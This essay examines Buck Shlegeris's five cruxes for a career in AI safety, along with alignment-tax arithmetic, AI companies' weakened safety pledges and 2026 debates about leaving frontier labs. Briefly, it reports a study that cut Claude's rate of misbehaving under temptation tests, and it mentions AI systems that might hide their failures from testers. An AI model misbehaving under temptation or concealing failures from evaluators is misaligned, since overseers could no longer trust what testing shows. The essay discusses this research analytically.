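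Shlegeris would have had a principled reason to distrust the remedy. He told the students that a safety solution should never rely on empirical facts about how machine learning works, because those facts may stop being true as systems get smarter. He thought safety researchers should know some machine learning, mainly so they have examples to check their theories against, just as a student of abstract algebra should know ten examples of a group.

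Technical AI safety research has mostly not been theoretical. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* organises about 800 links by research programme, and only about 65 are in its theory section. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work on improving models by repeatedly adjusting their outputs. The counts are approximate, and a commenter found made-up titles in one section.

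*Teaching Claude Why* is an example of this experimental work. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in their tests. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. They then tried conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Three million tokens of these worked as well as 85 million tokens of the temptation examples, and the model also did better in a broader audit.

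These are the kind of facts Shlegeris didn't want anyone to rely on. Kutasov and colleagues partly share his concern. They write that the methods may become less effective as models grow more capable, though they have seen no sign of this so far. But a method that eventually stops working can still be useful if its users notice in time. His rule is therefore much more persuasive for systems that could hide their failures from testers than for models whose failures testers can see and study.

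Barnett seems to have been right about where much of the progress would come from. That doesn't refute the third crux, which is only that people can do good ahead of time. Today's experiments are also early work if AGI is still some years away, and they involve far less guesswork about AGI's design than Shlegeris's relaxations did.

### The price of alignment

The fourth crux is whether developers would use good alignment solutions. This depends largely on the alignment tax, which is the extra cost or time needed to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Shlegeris put the chance that AGI developers would use a solution at more than 50% if it added 10% to the cost and a person could understand it after a day's thought. People at DeepMind and OpenAI told him they wanted their AI to be aligned because they didn't want to kill everyone, and he believed them.

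He was much more worried about a larger tax. Suppose an unaligned AGI costs $10 billion to build and an aligned one $100 billion, and both prices halve every year. If nobody will spend more than $5 billion, someone can build the unaligned system after one year and the aligned one after 4.3 years. The gap is about 3.3 years whatever the budget, because the aligned system always costs ten times as much and its price takes log₂ 10 years to fall by a factor of ten. With a tax of 10%, the gap is only about seven weeks.

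The delay would be shorter if costs fell faster. If the cost of building AGI fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman found for the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, the tenfold tax would cause a delay of about 11 months. A developer could avoid the delay by paying the full $100 billion before anyone else spends $10 billion.

Money might not help in the case Shlegeris thought most likely, in which an aligned system takes about three years longer to build. Careful developers would need a three-year lead over everyone else, and he didn't think they had one.

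A student objected that almost any software company will praise good security and then neglect it. Shlegeris agreed, and said "that's how we might all die". He was optimistic only that companies would adopt cheap solutions. Nanda found the comparison with security very compelling, and he worried most about subtle problems. Much of what MIRI thinks about sounded weird to him, and he doubted that companies would invest heavily in guarding against something so abstract. But he also thought safety research makes the most difference when the problem is subtle, since companies would fix an obvious one anyway. The work that looks most valuable under the third crux may therefore be the hardest to get anyone to use, which is the concern of the fourth.

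Sam Clarke, another commenter, accepted the argument for an AI that pursues one goal without limit, where the danger is obvious. He was less sure about a structural loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems and some of those systems come to seek influence. Life may keep improving at first, so a company might see little reason to replace an AI that maximises profit with one aligned to more complex human values. The wish not to be the person who killed everyone would not help much in this case, because no single decision would seem likely to kill everyone.

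It is also not enough for most developers to behave well. When a student asked about a person who wanted to cause havoc, Shlegeris said that in the long run society can't let anyone have the power to kill everyone. The US government already arrests people who try to make smallpox, and it might also require a licence to own more than a certain number of specialised AI chips. But he said he would feel "pretty screwed" if safety depended on governments understanding why and how to regulate those chips.

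### What AI companies have done

No complete alignment solution exists yet for companies to adopt or refuse, so the evidence on this crux is indirect. One encouraging sign is that Kutasov and colleagues say Anthropic has applied their methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. This fits Shlegeris's prediction that companies will adopt cheap solutions, since the advice conversations needed relatively little data. But the researchers work at Anthropic, so it isn't evidence that a company will adopt an outsider's idea or that a competitor will copy this one.

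The spread of quantum-resistant cryptography also suggests that organisations adopt safeguards more readily when doing so is less of a burden. Cloudflare says the new encryption has little effect on performance, and it is already in wide use. The new digital signatures are larger and require coordinated changes by many organisations, and their deployment has barely begun. Encryption has also spread faster because it is more urgent. An attacker can record messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists.

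Seven experts graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and the grades reflect the experts' judgement. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

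The panel credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework that includes commitments to third-party audits, and OpenAI with strong external testing. Five companies had published fuller frameworks, although they did so as legal deadlines approached in the US and EU. No company got more than a C− on preventing existential catastrophe. This is slightly better than in the December 2025 edition, when none scored above a D, as The Independent reported.

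Shlegeris relied on what people at the companies told him. The institute found that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public statements did not match the company's commercial conduct or its position on legislation. The people he spoke to may have been sincere, but they may not be the ones who decide. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, a power the panel wants removed. At xAI, the panel saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

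The strongest evidence against the fourth crux is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached agreed danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A pause is an alignment tax in the form of delay, and nobody can say beforehand how long it will last. These companies may still adopt a solution that costs 10% more, but they have given much less reason to expect that any of them would accept a three-year delay while a rival continued.

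## From five beliefs to a career decision

Even if the first four cruxes are true, Shlegeris could be wasting his time if his own research isn't what developers will need. His fifth crux is that his research is "the good kind", meaning that it deals with things people have to work out in advance. He couldn't tell the students what the research was, but he gave a reason for secrecy after one of them pointed out that safety research might accidentally help people build more capable AI. He thought research like his was especially likely to run into dangerous questions, because it often involves guessing what early AGI systems will look like.

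### Whom to trust

Shlegeris hadn't relied much on his own judgement in choosing the work. He mostly picked technical projects that Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, thought would be helpful. He felt able to judge Soares's thinking in some areas of physics, and found it really clever. Soares also said "pretty smart things" when they argued about AI safety.

A student asked Shlegeris why he trusted Soares's research directions rather than, say, Paul Christiano's. Shlegeris said he had once had the chance to try to work for either. He wasn't good at machine learning, which Christiano wanted, but he was good with functional programming and type theory, a branch of logic used in designing programming languages, which MIRI wanted. He asked Christiano how much worse his work would be at MIRI, and Christiano said four times worse. Shlegeris then considered whose view of which research mattered was likely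 to be right. He thought Soares, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, were all "way smarter" than he was. "That's two to one," he told the students, and he admitted that the story didn't make him sound very virtuous.

The argument from his skills is good, but the vote is not. Soares and Yudkowsky worked at the same institute on the same programme, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who reached their views separately. A clever person can also be wrong for years about a question on which they get little feedback. Nanda (2022), in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, suggests asking whether an expert would know if they were wrong, and deferring to people only on subjects where they have earned it. Soares's skill in physics is some evidence that he reasons well in general, but nobody could yet check his views on how to align AGI.

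In May 2020, Shlegeris wrote that people generally have better opinions the longer they have been in effective altruism. Richard Ngo replied that this fails wherever the whole movement is wrong, and complained that the post only discussed deferring to other members. Shlegeris accepted that members' opinions are correlated, and asked whether anything important followed. The correlation did matter for his own choice, because all three of his voters were people the movement already admired.

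By the time of the talk, Shlegeris had moved towards Christiano's worldview in many ways, and his skills were his only remaining reason to stay at MIRI. He thought Christiano would probably tell him to quit and work on building the AI safety movement.

### What became of the research

Eleven months after the talk, MIRI announced that its main line of private research had not worked. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that he had hoped to develop new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on modern machine learning methods. The project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether to blame the way they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that they were moving too slowly for how soon they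 thought AGI might come.

Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others turned to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) called this its biggest update of the year. Shlegeris later became chief technology officer of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, according to his website.

MIRI did not say who had worked on the failed project, and it was running other private research, so Shlegeris may have been working on something else. But the announcement still counts against the fifth crux, because he had accepted it largely on Soares's word, and Soares had now lost confidence in the programme he was most excited about. Marking that step with a "sorry" would make it easy to see which belief the announcement affects.

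### Fourteen per cent of what?

At the end of the talk, Shlegeris gave his confidence in each crux, assuming the earlier ones were true. The product of these figures is about 14%. The last column of the table shows what the product would be if he became certain of that row's belief and the other four figures stayed the same.

| Crux | Confidence | Product so far | Product if certain of this one |
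|---|---|---|---|
| AGI would be a big deal | 95% | 95% | 15% |
| It comes within 50 years and first | 60% | 57% | 23% |
| Thinking ahead can do good | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| Developers will use good solutions | 70% | 28% | 20% |
| His research is the good kind | 50% | 14% | 28% |

If Shlegeris became certain of the fifth crux, that his research was useful, the product would double. Certainty about the first, that AGI would matter, would barely change it. An hour spent checking the fifth was therefore worth far more to him than another hour on the first. Yet the fifth was the belief on which he deferred most to others, and the one outsiders could least help him test.

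In a note added after the talk, Shlegeris wrote that 14% was somewhat lower than his actual intuition for how enthusiastic he was about his work. G Gordon Worley III, a commenter, was surprised the figure was so high. Worley put the chance that any particular person's work on AI safety leads to a good outcome at under 1%, and thought the work was worth doing only because the payoff would be so large. Another commenter, reallyeli, asked, "14% chance of what?" and suspected that Shlegeris and Worley were estimating different things.

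Romeo Stevens answered that it was the chance that all five propositions are true in the direction that favours working on AI over something else. That did not satisfy reallyeli, who asked how anyone could tell in hindsight whether the choice had been right. Being right might mean that the work had obviously saved the world, or that the person would make the same choice again knowing how things turned out. Stevens replied that this was a separate proposition with its own cruxes, because it judges the decision by its result and not by what the person knew at the time.

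Stevens's reading is closest to what Shlegeris did, and it makes the two estimates compatible. All five beliefs can be true and the research can still make no difference, perhaps because somebody else solves the problem first or nobody does. If there is a 14% chance that all five are true, and a 5% chance that his work changes the outcome if they are, then he has a 0.7% chance of changing the outcome, which is within Worley's limit.

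Even on this reading, the five figures aren't all the same kind of thing. Shlegeris said that the third isn't naturally a probability and is more like a weighting for how much less useful early work is. He worded the second as AGI being "plausibly" soon, but someone who gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving within 50 years should be almost certain that its arrival is plausible. His 60% for that belief makes more sense as the chance that AGI arrives in that time and before any other big deal. That would imply about an 86% chance that nothing else comes first, given that AGI arrives within the 50 years. The 14% is therefore a rough score for how well his reasons hold together, and I wouldn't read much into its second digit.

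It also doesn't determine which job he should take. A job with an 80% chance of doing some good is worse than one with a 14% chance if the second would do more than about six times as much good when it works, and the five cruxes don't include how much good a job would do. They also do little to help him choose between jobs that depend on the same beliefs. The first four cruxes supported working for Christiano about as well as they supported working for MIRI, so the choice depended on whose research was better and where Shlegeris would be more useful. He also said that he multiplies the value of projects he really enjoys by two or three, which is at least as large an effect as becoming certain of the fifth crux.

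### Other ways to be useful

Shlegeris's case assumes that research helps by solving the technical problem. Rohin Shah commented that only the first two beliefs would be cruxes for him, because he also cared about other benefits. Research done now trains people who can analyse the problem later, when there is more evidence about what powerful AI looks like. It can establish safety researchers as the people whom developers consult. It can also influence strategy, because nobody wants an unsafe system, and developers are less likely to build a risky one if research has shown which systems are risky. These benefits don't depend on today's research producing a solution, or on anyone adopting one.

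Only the first two figures apply to such a path, and their product is 57%. This is an upper bound, because the people who are trained also have to stay in the field, and developers have to listen to them. Shlegeris had told the students that early work can also damage a field's reputation. He said some people think MIRI "completely screwed up AI safety for everyone" by being crazy on the internet for years, so that respected machine-learning researchers now associate the subject with some annoying person they once met. He considered this a real concern.

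He agreed with Shah that these were plausible and important ways for research to help, and said people should think about which of them they are aiming for. He had told another commenter that researchers who aim to build a community tend to do different research from his, partly because of that aim. So if the direct case for a project looks weak, a person can't justify it as field-building without also asking whether it is a good way to train or persuade people.

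If one project can help in several ways, multiplying the probabilities of the steps in only one of them underestimates the project's chance of helping. Yudkowsky described this in 2016 as one of three errors in what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone breaks an event into stages, assigns each a probability and multiplies them to get a very small number. The other two errors are failing to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages, and choosing middling probabilities for stages that are nearly certain. His example was Nate Silver's forecast in August 2015 that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Silver reached by listing six stages and giving each a 50% chance. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

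Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, was to work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made his probabilities conditional and that he saw only one serious route to revival. He admitted that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and adjust fully for what they would teach you. But he still thought listing the stages was a good tool, because it makes people think through the steps, and businesses get decent results using it to predict how many potential customers will buy. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Another commenter, named as Buck in a later reply and presumably Shlegeris, called the supposed fallacy "dumb" and worried more about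 people who are overconfident because their models are too simple.

Shlegeris meant to avoid the error about conditional probabilities, but he may have made the one about middling figures. He wouldn't go above 95% on anything because of a "terrible error" he had once made, and his other four numbers lie between 50% and 70%. Small changes to such figures can together change the product a lot. If the first belief were 99% likely and each of the others ten percentage points more likely than he said, the product would be 27%, nearly double what his numbers give.

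The error about alternative routes is the most serious here, because he agreed that they exist. Suppose that, if the first two cruxes hold, field-building has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of making his work worthwhile, independently of the direct route. At least one of the two routes would then succeed about 47% of the time. Multiplying that by the 57% chance that the first two cruxes hold gives about 27% again. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, making a conclusion look likely by listing many ways it could be true and slightly overestimating each.

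### Trying it for yourself

Nanda cites the talk as a good example of reasoning from an inside view, meaning from one's own model of the question rather than from trust in others. Nanda recommends forming an inside view by opening a blank document, setting a timer for an hour and writing out the case that AI safety is the most important problem to work on. Nanda suggests that anyone who runs out of things to write go back over whatever seems confusing or dodgy and add every counterargument they can think of.

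He also recommends splitting a large claim into smaller ones and then splitting those. "It is valuable to work on reducing the risk from AGI" might become four claims: that AGI will probably arrive within 50 years, that by default it would want to do something catastrophic, that it would probably succeed, and that people can do something today to make this less likely. A person can stop at any level and still understand the question better.

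But the advice to form his own view nearly drove Nanda out of the field. He thought it meant he had to work out by himself, before graduating, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research was best, even though he could see that many smart people disagreed. It helped him to take a year out for three research internships, knowing he could go into finance if they went badly. He now tells people that they can act without an inside view, and that some may do better to find someone they trust and follow their advice.

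He even expects that deferring to a majority vote of five leading alignment researchers would be more accurate than most people's own views. Shah answered that this mostly misses the point, because researchers need an inside view to do good research even if deferring would make their beliefs more accurate. In his example, Bob asks Alice, an expert, what to work on, and she says "robustness", meaning roughly that AI systems should keep working in unfamiliar conditions. Her answer leaves out most of what she knows about which kinds of robustness would help. If Bob starts a robustness project without that knowledge, he may have a 1% chance of valuable progress, compared with 50% on a topic he understands. Even if Alice is more likely than Bob to be right about which topic matters more, robustness would have to be 50 times as valuable as his topic to make up for this.

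Shah allowed an exception if Alice is there to supervise, since Bob can then carry out her plan. This describes Shlegeris's position at MIRI quite well, with Soares as Alice. The exception makes his deference more reasonable as a way of working, but it doesn't help if he chose the wrong person to defer to.

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose a hospital statistician gets a job offer from a non-profit that tests AI models. If she stays where she is and donates part of her salary, she is 90% sure of doing a modest amount of good. She guesses that the new job would do 20 times as much good as the donations, but only if four beliefs are all true.

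| Belief | Confidence | Why she believes it | She declines below |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models will soon be able to do serious damage | 80% | Her own reading | 50% |
| Outside testers can find the danger before release | 60% | Published tests | 38% |
| Companies will act on what the testers find | 50% | A friend at the non-profit says so | 31% |
| She would do the job clearly better than the next applicant | 30% | A guess | 19% |

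The four confidences multiply to 7.2%. Multiplying that by 20 gives 1.44 for the job, compared with 0.9 for staying, so she should accept. Staying becomes the better choice if the product falls below 4.5%. The last column shows how low her confidence in each belief would have to fall for that to happen if the others stayed the same.

Her guess about the other applicants is the easiest to check. If the hiring manager says that several of them were about as good and her confidence falls to 10%, she should stay at the hospital. She could also ask her friend for an example of a company changing a release because of a test. She should examine the factor of 20 as closely as any of the beliefs, because if it were 12, she should decline even if her beliefs stayed the same.

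### Leaving or staying in 2026

People who work on AI safety still explain their career choices in public, often much as Shlegeris did. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls a summary of the hypotheses he and his colleagues at the grant-maker set out to investigate: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." "Soon" and "big" correspond roughly to Shlegeris's first two cruxes. Such hypotheses can support a career in AI safety, but they don't settle whether to work at a funder or a company. Carlsmith moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models.

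*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) comes nearer to an end-to-end story. Benton believes that competition makes every leading company underinvest in safety, and that restraining them requires political will, which he doubts will appear while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing. He thinks independent checks would let outsiders see this, so he was joining METR to help show that such checks are possible. He gives no probabilities, but a reader can still see what might change his mind, such as evidence that governments ignore what the checks reveal.

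Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in October 2026 and urged researchers who prioritise safety to leave the leading companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that safety teams are not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safe AI, which he tells readers lacks "people like you".

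The following month, Halberstadt (2026) argued in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* against refusing such jobs or resigning from them. He thinks any position a worried person turns down will go to someone equally talented who doesn't care about existential risk, so refusing won't slow the company. He adds that people inside have more influence, and that a resignation attracts more attention than a refusal to apply.

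Much of this disagreement depends on who would fill the vacancy. If Halberstadt is right that the replacement would care less about safety, leaving reduces safety somewhat without slowing anything, unless the person who leaves does much more good elsewhere. If the replacement would care just as much, which seems quite likely for a job on a safety team, most of his case for staying disappears. Companies could provide evidence by saying how many strong applicants they reject for safety roles and what those people go on to do.

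Safety researchers also have personal reasons to reach Halberstadt's conclusion. Douglas (2026) argues in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that funding, status and the wish for a mentor at a leading company pull people towards cooperating with the companies and make junior researchers wary of criticising them. Bengio says he fell into motivated reasoning himself, and for a long time believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. As a partial safeguard, Halberstadt recommends stating publicly, before taking the job, what would make you leave. This records a crux while the person still has little to lose by being honest about it.
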